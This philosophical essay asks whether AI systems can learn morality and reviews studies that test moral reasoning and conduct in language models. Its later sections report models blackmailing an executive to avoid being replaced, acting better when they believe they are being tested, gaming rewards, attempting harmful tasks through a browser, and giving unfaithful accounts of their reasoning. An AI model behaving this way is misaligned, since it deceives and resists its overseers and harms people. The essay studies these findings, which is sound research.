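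Training can aim at the abilities Hills describes, because they are things a learner can do. A network that learns only from verdicts may get good at drawing conclusions from reasons in new cases, but it won't learn to explain anything. Language models can explain their verdicts and follow other people's explanations, but their explanations may have little to do with how they reached the verdicts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models made concrete judgements that did not fit their abstract principles and adapted their justifications to who seemed to be asking. People do this too, and some of these studies are several years old.

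*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that good answers about moral scenarios do not show that a model has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them. That is true, but such answers don't show that the model lacks them either.

### Acting for the right reasons

Someone can understand why honesty is right and still be honest only for the money. Immanuel Kant's example is a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly asks why the grocer deserves no moral credit. She thinks he does the right thing by accident, and that this would be true even if the market always rewarded honesty. The explanation therefore can't just be that his motive is unreliable because dishonesty sometimes pays. Similarly, someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal is reading a great novel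 by accident.

On Arpaly's account, people deserve moral praise for a right act if they do it for the reasons that make it right, and they deserve more praise the more deeply they care about those reasons. They don't have to think of those reasons as moral, and wanting to do the right thing is not enough. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who thinks killing people is generally fine, but that he must not kill fellow Jews. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. He does the right thing out of a sense of duty, but Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

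Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is the reverse case. Huck believes that helping Jim escape from slavery amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes that he is a bad boy. As Arpaly reads the story, Huck can't betray Jim largely because he has come to see him as a person like himself. On this reading, Huck acts for a good moral reason while believing that he is doing wrong. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, asks whether philosophers have identified Huck's motives correctly. But Arpaly's argument requires only that such a boy could exist, and most people know someone who behaves better than their opinions would lead them to.

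Huck couldn't explain why helping Jim is right, so he would fail Hills's test of understanding. If Arpaly is right, Huck still deserves praise, and a machine might act for the right reasons without having a moral theory or being able to justify its actions.

Some philosophers object that people like Huck do the right thing only by accident, because they care about something that happens to make an act right and not about whether it is right. For example, a nurse whose only concern is to respect patients' requests for privacy usually acts well, but acts badly when a request would conceal a fatal omission. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, replies that some reasons are conditional, and that acting on them no longer looks accidental once we recognise their conditions. A nurse might treat a request for privacy as decisive only when nobody's life is at risk. *One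 Desire Too Many* defends the related view that a virtuous person need not have a separate desire to do whatever is right.

Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, also ties moral worth to the reasons that make an act right. On this view, if an act is right because it maximises total welfare, a nurse who sits up with a frightened patient purely for the patient's sake seems to have the wrong motive. Markovits takes such implausible results as an objection to utilitarianism. They also show why it is hard to test whether a machine acts for the right reasons. The testers must first decide which features make acts right, and moral theories disagree about that.

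An assistant that learned to treat patients well because this earned points looks a lot like Kant's grocer, but the reward only explains how it acquired the behaviour. It may now respond to something else. Evolution favoured parents who looked after their children because those parents left more descendants, but parents don't get up in the night for that reason. Training might leave the assistant with a policy that responds to danger, or with one that responds to whatever predicts a high score. The second outcome is worse, and it does happen, since some models have learned to game their rewards.

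One may also doubt whether a machine acts for reasons at all. Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes a reason that explains what someone did from a consideration on which they acted. If you miss a lecture because you overslept, oversleeping explains your absence, but you didn't act on it. You would be acting on it if you saw a doctor because you constantly oversleep. Similarly, the danger of the drug might cause the assistant to call the doctor without the assistant taking the danger to favour the call.

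In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that autonomous weapons could not appreciate reasons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that such arguments assume a machine that follows rules its programmers wrote, and neglect neural networks and machine learning. This reply answers the objection about fixed rules, but a learned policy could still react to danger without treating it as a reason. The home-care assistant's makers could at least find out which features change its behaviour.

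### Aristotle's conditions

Aristotle holds that people become just by doing just acts, and he considers the objection that anyone who does just acts must already be just. He answers that someone can write a grammatical sentence by chance, or because another person told him what to write, without being a grammarian. In the crafts, a good product is enough, but a person acts justly only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging character.

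The condition about knowledge is the easiest for a machine to meet. An assistant that calls the doctor because it sees a blue box doesn't know that it is reporting a dangerous omission, but one that reliably recognises dangerous omissions, even when the packaging is unfamiliar, comes much closer to knowing this. It wouldn't need a general theory of morality, since Aristotle didn't think a virtuous person needed one.

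It is harder to say what it would mean for a machine to choose an act for its own sake. Suppose the clinic stops giving the assistant points after training, and the assistant still calls the doctor when it should. It can't be calling to earn more points, but it may still be pursuing whatever used to earn them, or repeating what it did in training. The nurse calls because someone's life is in danger, and would look for another way to help if the telephone didn't work. If the assistant did the same, that would be good evidence that its goal wasn't just to make calls, but it would leave open whether the assistant valued the patient's safety or had only learned to bring it about.

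One argument for requiring a stable character is that someone who is kind only when in a good mood is not a kind person. But Arpaly thinks stability matters mainly as evidence of how deeply someone cares. Her example is Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in 26 years. His record speaks well of him if it comes from devotion to his students, but not if he would have been just as reliable managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory. Someone who began to care deeply about students a few months ago could deserve as much credit as Steve.

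A trained network whose weights stay fixed is more constant than any human being, but it can still behave well in one setting and badly in another. Dubiński and colleagues' retrained models, for instance, still misbehaved when told to format their answers like code. Arpaly remarks that a person in comfortable circumstances may be a fair-weather friend for many years. Likewise, even if the assistant behaved well on ten thousand evenings in ordinary homes, the clinic would learn little about what it would do in a crisis.

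*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. But this ability doesn't show that a model's character is unstable, just as an actor can play a murderer convincingly without having an unstable character. It would be more worrying if a model's own conduct towards a patient changed because she used a different greeting or the clinic used a different form.

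### Feeling and authority

When the trainee rushes a resident, it bothers her afterwards. Sharkey (2020), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, doubts that a robot could develop morality without such feelings. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces human morality to the biology of mammals. Mammals feel anxious when they or their young are in danger, and feel pleasure when they are safe and in company. More complex social relationships grew out of these feelings. Sharkey argues that because a robot has no living body, it can't feel pain or care about itself, so it has no concern to extend to others. Without guilt or regret, it is hard to see how a robot could reflect on what it has done and build a morality of its own.

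Sharkey also warns against reading moral feeling into behaviour. In experiments by Alan Winfield and colleagues, a robot tried to stop other robots, which stood in for humans, from falling into a hole. When two of them were in danger at once, it sometimes hesitated, as if unable to decide which to save. This hesitation is not evidence of anguish, because the programmers had given the robot no way to choose between them.

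These are good reasons not to infer feelings from conduct, but they don't show that a moral learner must have feelings. Churchland's account explains how mammals came to care about one another, and there may be other ways to become sensitive to what others need. Sharkey reports the psychologist Bertram Malle's suggestion that robots may need less empathy than people do, because people need it partly to balance their selfishness. Jesse Prinz thinks empathy is neither necessary for moral judgement nor very motivating, but he thinks morality does require emotions such as anger and guilt. Railton, by contrast, thinks sensitivity to morally relevant features requires no feeling.

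Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, goes furthest, arguing that an entity could act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding without being conscious. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, but it can lead someone travelling to Zurich to pack her passport. Someone writing on a whiteboard may also want a marker pen without any particular feeling of wanting it. These examples are convincing for beliefs and practical aims, but less so for concern about other people, because most of us think that caring about someone's fear involves feeling something.

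Arpaly's account of concern suggests a compromise. She treats concern as a kind of desire and describes three imperfect signs of it: what people feel, what they notice, and how much it takes to stop them from acting. A machine without feelings could still notice that a patient's hands shake, and keep trying to get help when that was difficult. It would then have much of what makes concern useful to the patient, though whether it cared about her would remain in dispute.

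Robert Sparrow raises a different objection in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021). Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. Suppose the patient's daughter wonders whether to hide a diagnosis from her mother. A friend who once lied to his own dying father can tell her that she will regret it, and she may take this seriously because she knows how much he regrets that lie. A machine could print the same sentence, but on Sparrow's account it would lack that force because the machine has not lived through anything similar.

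Some kinds of advice plausibly depend on the adviser having lived a life, but this is less plausible for knowledge of right and wrong. A young nurse with little experience may be right that the daughter shouldn't lie, and may have an excellent argument. The argument would be just as good in an anonymous letter. Not having lived a life limits a machine's authority as an adviser more than its ability to learn which acts are wrong.

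Another question is who answers for mistakes. Sparrow argued in a 2007 article that when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible, and that punishing the machine makes little sense if it can't suffer. The Gradient's article defends giving socially useful robots a kind of machine guilt, which would help them correct their errors. If the assistant wrongly disclosed a patient's secret, such a signal could make it more careful next time. But the patient might also want someone to apologise and make amends, not just a lower chance of future disclosures.

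Sharkey also describes Deborah Johnson's worry that calling machines moral agents distances their designers and users from their responsibility. A landmine goes off without any further human decision, but people are still responsible for it because they made and placed it. They would also be responsible for a mine that decided when to explode. This is a good reason for the clinic to remain answerable for its assistant, however much the assistant has learned. But it is not evidence that the assistant has failed to learn, since children learn a great deal about right and wrong before anyone holds them fully responsible.

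### What dispositions can provide

Functionalists hold that something is a belief, a desire or an understanding because of what it does, whatever it is made of. A functionalist about morality can therefore accept many of the requirements above and restate them as dispositions. On this view, an assistant understands why it should report a missed dose if it can explain why and handle related cases. It responds to the danger if it would have acted differently had the drug been harmless.

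In Sharkey's summary of their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguish "operational morality", where any moral significance depends entirely on the designers and users, from "functional morality", where the machine itself can assess moral challenges and respond to them. Machines acquire functional morality by becoming more autonomous and more sensitive to ethically relevant facts. Wallach and Allen leave open whether any machine could become a full moral agent.

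Howard and Muntean argue in *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017) that artificial morality is possible within what they call "moral dispositional functionalism". Their model learns patterns from data on human behaviour instead of following rules. It combines neural networks with evolutionary computation, in which programs vary and the better ones survive. Howard and Muntean compare this process with the way people develop moral traits, and present the result as a form of virtue ethics for machines.

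The functionalist reply is convincing about understanding, because people also judge one another's understanding by what they can do. But the relevant dispositions must include how a system would act in cases it never encounters. The assistant that relies on blue boxes was always disposed to ignore a dangerous drug in a white box, even if it never encountered one.

Learning morality requires more than giving the right verdict in every possible case. If every entry in the earlier table of 1,048,576 descriptions of a refusal were correct, the table would pass any test that changed the features and checked the verdict. But each entry is independent of the others, so if the clinic found that it had undervalued privacy, someone would have to reconsider each of the 524,288 entries in which the patient has asked for it. A nurse who changed her mind about privacy would see many of these cases differently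 at once. A functionalist can explain this difference by saying that internal organisation matters too, including whether the same reason affects many verdicts in a connected way. Learning as approximation specifies only the verdicts, so it doesn't guarantee this organisation.

Feeling is a harder problem for functionalism, because a being could in principle do everything a caring nurse does and feel nothing. Functionalists may reply, as Semler argues, that moral agency doesn't need the feeling. Accountability is difficult for another reason: it also depends on how other people can treat the agent. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) proposes a theory of moral agency that combines an agent's capacities with the human practices it takes part in, and wants developers to build moral machines with those practices in mind. On such a view, an assistant might have learned a good deal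 of morality, yet the patient might still be unable to hold it to account.

A system that scores as well as possible on its performance measure, or matches the target function on nearly all cases like its examples, would necessarily meet some of the requirements for learning morality. It might also meet the others, but its success wouldn't guarantee that.

| Requirement | Which kind of learning would secure it | Reason |
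|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on familiar kinds of case | Both | The measure and the labels must be right |
| Proof that a verdict is correct | Improvement in mathematics, neither in morality | A checker can score the steps of a proof but can't supply moral premises |
| Understanding why an act is right | Both, so far as it consists of abilities | Training must cover explanations as well as verdicts |
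| Acting for the reasons that make the act right | Neither | Different reasons can lead to the same score and the same outputs |
| Knowing what one is doing | Both, under favourable conditions | The cases must separate the danger from signs such as the colour of a box |
| Choosing the act for its own sake | Neither | An agent can do the right thing as a means to something else |
| A stable character | Neither | Good conduct in familiar situations may not continue in new ones |
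| Feeling | Neither | A system might behave well without feeling anything |
| Accountability | Neither | It also depends on the agent's relations with other people |

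## Tests of moral reasons and conduct in language models

One language model might advise a nurse to report a missed heart pill because missing it is dangerous, while another might give the same advice, word for word, because most of the advice in its training text ended that way. To distinguish them, testers have to find cases in which the two models would answer differently. They then have to find out whether a model acts on its answers.

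### Performance and competence

In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and several universities, published "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" in Nature. It asks how to tell whether a model has moral competence, which means giving appropriate answers because of the relevant considerations, or only moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers for whatever reason. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explains the paper with help from its co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. In recent studies many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to other people's, including that of the New York Times's ethics column. Some researchers concluded that models have moral expertise, but May thinks this goes too far, because plausible advice shows only performance.

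Competence matters mainly because a model will face cases nobody has tested. A hospital that wants a model to help allocate organs can try it on a few hundred past patients, but next year's patients will be different. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well in widespread use. A narrow machine such as Moor's cash machine can be reliable without competence because engineers can check everything it does, which they can't do for a model that answers questions about anything.

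Haas and colleagues describe three challenges for testers. One, the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Models' training data includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so testers need new cases. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a model that only imitates moral reasoning as lacking stable commitments.

Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations bear on a case and affect one another. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, for example, but not if you are planning a surprise party. A competent model has to take the party into account and ignore irrelevant details, such as the day of the week.

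The remaining challenge is pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and areas of life, so testers can't always say which answer is right. Haas and colleagues suggest addressing this may take a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

Models also have weaknesses that tests designed for people don't look for. In one example the roadmap describes, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. Testers therefore need to ask each question in several formats.

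The roadmap calls for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. Adversarial tests are designed to make a model fail if it only imitates moral competence, for example by presenting a case that resembles a familiar wrong but lacks the feature that makes the familiar case wrong. Confirmatory tests provide positive evidence of competence when a model passes them. Testers can change one consideration at a time and check that the model's verdict changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

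### A test worked through

In one of the roadmap's examples, artificial insemination would make a man the half-brother of the child he raises. *Moral evaluations*, a set of slides by Moore and Gottlieb for a Stanford class, presents two versions of such a case. A married couple want a child, but the husband is infertile and doesn't know it. In one version, his father agrees to help, insists on having sex with the wife, and asks her to hide it. In the other, his father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents.

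In both versions the child's genetic father is its grandfather, so both look like incest. A model that reacted only to this resemblance would condemn both. But the father and the wife are not blood relatives, and in the clinic version nobody deceives anyone.

This pair works well as an adversarial test. It is less useful for confirming competence, because the method and the husband's consent change together. A model that disapproved of sex outside marriage and cared nothing about deceit would also tell the two versions apart. Testers can separate the two considerations by adding two more versions:

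| Does everyone know and agree? | Method | Verdict based on consent | Verdict based on method | Verdict based on resemblance to incest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Sex | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| No | Clinic | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| Yes | Sex | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Yes | Clinic | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |

The middle two rows show whether a model is responding to consent or to method. A model that guessed would produce the consent pattern in one story once in 16 tries, but in five separate stories only about once in a million. The testers should also add irrelevant details, such as the colour of the clinic's walls, and check that the model's answers stay the same.

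A model could still get the pattern right for a poor reason, such as the reassuring tone of words like "licensed" and "full disclosure". To rule this out, the testers could describe the husband's agreement in plain language, or put the same words into a story in which the clinic lies to him.

People also disagree about the verdicts. Some religious traditions reject sperm donation even when everyone consents, and many people would condemn the third version too. Testers can avoid part of this disagreement by scoring comparisons between versions, because someone who objects to all four can still agree that deceiving the husband makes things worse.

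### When nobody points out what matters

*Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 conference paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with some standard answer. Thirty-three asked the models to justify their verdicts. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, and none investigated whether the justifications were the real basis of the verdicts.

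Almost all the papers also used cases where someone had already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. The home-care assistant would have to notice a problem among hours of ordinary conversation, without anyone asking whether it should tell the doctor.

Kilov and colleagues tried to test this ability. They divide moral competence into five parts: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and recognising what else one would need to know. In their experiment with published dilemmas, no model did worse than the public. They then wrote 12 new stories with less moral language and more irrelevant detail.

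In one story, reproduced in the longer version of Kilov and colleagues' paper, Ethan inspects homes for a cat rescue. He visits a family with three thin children in threadbare clothes, who try to hug him. Boxes and bags cover the floors, a train passes, and dogs bark. Ethan reports that the home isn't suitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else. The question is then what else, if anything, Ethan should do. The story never uses the word "neglect", but a good adviser would wonder whether the children are being neglected, while remembering that a poor family is not necessarily neglectful.

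Another 586 people compared pairs of answers without being told that some came from models. The statistical method gives each model a score relative to the human answers, which converts into a probability by the same formula that reward models use. The table shows how often a rater would prefer the model's list of relevant features to the human one:

| Model | Published dilemmas | New stories |
|---|---|---|
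| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features of the new stories. No model did clearly worse than people at giving reasons or reaching conclusions. This fits the idea that models of that period reasoned fairly well about the features they identified but identified fewer of them than people did.

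However, the models could not have seen the new stories in training, and these stories also used less moral language and contained more clutter than the published ones. The experiment can't show which of these differences made the models do worse. GPT-4o also helped rewrite the stories, which might have made them easier for it.

The raters' judgments are another weakness. They agreed with the majority 73% of the time, but with eight or nine raters per comparison, guessing would produce about 64% agreement. They also rated moral philosophers no higher than members of the public. This may be because philosophers are no better at such cases, or because untrained raters can't recognise when they are.

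*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested the effect of irrelevant material more directly by adding it to everyday scenarios. Unpleasant additions changed the probability that GPT-4.1 gave to the answer "it's wrong" by an average of 35 percentage points. Neutral additions changed it by 23 points, so the emotional content explains only part of the effect. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that slightly rewording 30 scenarios also made models' ratings less like people's.

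The models Kilov and colleagues tested are now outdated, but their results show that a good score on tidy cases did not guarantee a good score on untidy ones. This is still a reason to test newer models on both.

### Grading the reasoning

When reasonable people disagree about a verdict, testers can grade the reasoning instead. *MoReBench* (Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,000 dilemmas in which either a person asks for advice or an AI system has to act. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas, each weighted from −3 to +3.

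For the home-care patient, the criteria might be "notes that missing this drug is dangerous" (+3), "considers her wish for privacy" (+2) and "suggests deceiving her" (−3). Avoiding deception counts for 3 points, so an answer that notes the danger, ignores privacy and avoids deception gets 6 of the 8 available points, or 75%. In the benchmark, a language model grades the answers. It scored about 76 for agreement with human graders, on a scale where 100 is perfect, so a fair number of individual grades are wrong.

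Chiu and colleagues graded the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for the second figure, but the models' individual scores average 47.9%.) High scores in mathematics or programming did not predict high scores on this test.

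*MoReBench*, a project summary by Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), describes a dilemma about an AI chess tutor. Students rely on it so much that they have stopped thinking for themselves, but giving them less help might hurt their chances in an important tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned that the tutor could hinder learning but did not take the point further. GPT-5-mini weighed the two concerns against each other and suggested adjusting the help to each student.

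But a low score on such a test may not mean poor reasoning, because companies often publish only a summary of a model's intermediate reasoning, and a summary can leave out steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 27% of the criteria for logical reasoning, the lowest share of the 14 models. When other researchers later graded written answers instead, it ranked first on a similar list.

Chiu and colleagues also asked experts to write good arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the cases. These averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so a perfect score is unrealistic even for experts. These figures are hard to compare with the models' percentages because the paper's formula allows scores as low as −1, while its explanation gives a minimum of 0.

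The later researchers were Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*. Lazar had also worked on the survey and on the experiments with Kilov, so this is partly a reply from inside the sceptical camp. Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers had listed criteria while the models had written essays. An essay that develops one line of argument will leave out much that belongs on a list. They therefore asked models to write lists of criteria for 100 of the cases, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists these contained:

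| Model | Score for its essay | Share of the philosophers' list in its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |

The table supports the paper's claim that the models could identify more than their essays showed. But two small, old models did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing lists. Either small models are surprisingly good at identifying moral considerations, or the task is too easy, since a long list of general considerations has a good chance of including whatever a philosopher thought of. It would help to know how much of one philosopher's list would appear in another's.

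Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rules, which called for criteria that most good answers would meet. Some required a particular line of argument or combined two requirements, such as "suitable and humane". GPT-5.4 proposed new wording for these criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. The revision changed 44% of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

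Some of that rise is surely a fair correction, but more general criteria are easier to satisfy, so scores would have risen even if the original criteria had been fair. After the changes, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9%, so the test can't measure much of what the better model adds. The philosophers also mentioned effects on careers and institutions, among other things, more often than the models did, while the models added a great deal about balanced framing and practical steps.

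Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas and leave open whether models answer for the right sort of reasons. The newest models they tested were available by June 2026 and are already well behind the best of late 2026. The later models are probably better at this kind of analysis, which makes it more important to know whether they use it when they act.

### From stated values to conduct

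A model's general values, its verdicts on particular cases and its actions can be inconsistent with one another. In 2024 José Luiz Nunes and colleagues gave two questionnaires from moral psychology to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which are both now obsolete. One questionnaire covers how much broad concerns such as fairness and loyalty matter, and the other covers how wrong particular acts are. The models were reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but their general answers did not match their verdicts on particular acts.

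*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) proposes a test that requires no list of correct answers. If a model puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience, it should also put honesty above obedience. A model that chose at random would pass 75% of the time with three values, but only about 12% of the time with all the comparisons among five. Failing would suggest that the model has no stable ranking. The test is fair only if the context stays the same, because a sensible person might rank loyalty above honesty among friends and below it in court. It measures only consistency, so a model that always ranked obedience first would also pass.

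A model may give good verdicts but act differently. In another 2024 study, Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues compared models as chatbots with the same models controlling a web browser. The models often refused harmful requests in conversation but tried to carry them out in the browser. After people reworded the requests, a browser agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, and one based on o1-preview attempted 63. One explanation is that developers trained the models to refuse in conversation, and this training did not fully carry over to controlling a browser.

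In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested whether models would harm a company that employed them. In a simulated office, a model with access to the company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of trials and GPT-4.1 in up to 80%. The researchers had deliberately left few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't predict how often models would do this in a real office. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, so correctly judging an act to be wrong did not always stop a model from doing it.

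These models are also out of date. The more recent case of OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the problem persists, but the news report of its deception in internal tests doesn't show whether the model would have condemned its own behaviour if asked.

People, too, can fail to act on their moral views. For a 2014 paper, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that about 60% of ethicists thought it wrong to eat meat regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten meat at their last evening meal, which was not clearly different from the other professors' 45%. People don't usually take this gap as evidence that ethicists misunderstand arguments about animals. Snoswell and colleagues likewise treat understanding moral reasons and acting on them as separate abilities, and think that models are much better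 at the first.

They suggest that if a model can recognise good moral reasoning better than it can produce it, developers could use its judgements as rewards to improve its conduct. This could work, but the model being trained might learn to satisfy the judge instead, as in other cases of reward gaming. Testers would therefore need to measure conduct with methods that had played no part in the training.

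### What tests can establish

Suppose the home-care assistant makes no mistakes on 500 randomly chosen refusals. Its testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.6%, since an assistant with a higher rate would get all 500 right less than 5% of the time. They would need about 30,000 refusals without a mistake to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.01%. These figures apply only to refusals like those in the test, and only if the testers know the right answers.

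Tests of conduct also depend on the assistant behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. In one version of Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real, but in 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Models that are good at recognising tests may look better behaved than they are. Testers can respond by making tests more realistic or by studying records of ordinary use.

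Some limits on testing are mathematical. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof resembles the earlier one about harm. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first and then answers moral questions as a perfectly moral program would. The second program computes the moral function only if the first finishes, so a procedure that recognised every moral program could also determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

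If morality is uncomputable, the theorem does not apply, because no program computes the moral function. A procedure for checking whether a given program computes it would be correct but useless if it always answered "no".

The theorem also allows people to learn a lot about particular programs. If they knew the right verdicts, they could check every entry in the earlier table of 1,048,576 refusals. Engineers could prove that a home-care assistant never records a dose as taken unless a sensor shows that the patient opened the box. This would rule out one way of cheating, though it would not prove that the assistant is moral.

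A large language model with fixed weights and a maximum input and output length is a finite object, so in principle someone could test it on every input. In practice there are too many: with 100,000 possible word fragments, there are 10^5000 inputs of 1,000 fragments. This obstacle comes from the size of the task rather than from Rice's theorem. Testers of language models are in much the same position as examiners of doctors, who license candidates after a limited number of questions and then monitor their work.

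### Looking inside a model

Testers can ask a model how it reached its answer, but its explanation may be wrong. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and identified the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The clinic could test its assistant in the same way by adding a note that the director likes staff to report everything. If the note changed the verdict but the explanation mentioned only the patient's safety, the explanation would be incomplete.

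Researchers can also examine the activations of a network's hidden units, as Guarini did with the 24 in his network. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites work in which a simple linear classifier could identify broad moral concerns from these activations, particularly in a model's middle layers. So models represent something that corresponds to these concerns, even though nobody explicitly trained them to.

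But a model can represent a consideration without using it. The home-care assistant might represent both that a drug is dangerous and that its box is blue, but base its verdict only on the colour. To test this, researchers can run the model on a refusal of a dangerous drug in a white box and save the hidden values that seem to represent danger. Then they run it on a refusal of a harmless drug, also in a white box, and replace the corresponding values with the saved ones. If the verdict changes from "don't tell" to "tell", those values influence the verdict. Researchers can test the values that seem to represent colour in the same way.

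Researchers can test a model's reasons by replacing the internal values that seem to represent a consideration, such as danger, and checking whether the verdict changes. This is better evidence about reasons than a correct answer or a persuasive explanation, but it can mislead. The values that researchers label "danger" may also represent hospitals, urgency or a worried tone. Replacing them can put the network into a state that no real case would produce. A model may also be able to reach the same verdict in several ways, so blocking one may not change it.

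In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had given a false account of its reasoning in this way. A user had suggested an answer to a sum that was too hard for the model, and the model wrote out what looked like a calculation. By tracing its internal steps, the researchers found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer and chosen an intermediate result that would lead there. The same method could in principle expose a moral argument that a model had constructed to please the person asking. However, Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the model they studied was small.

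Researchers also have to interpret what the tracing finds. Suppose they found that the assistant gave a patient's age nearly as much weight as the danger of the drug. That might be prejudice against old people, or a sensible response to the greater harm a missed dose often does them. To tell these apart, the researchers could check whether age still mattered when the assistant had full information about the medical risk. If it did, they would have to decide whether age should matter apart from that risk.
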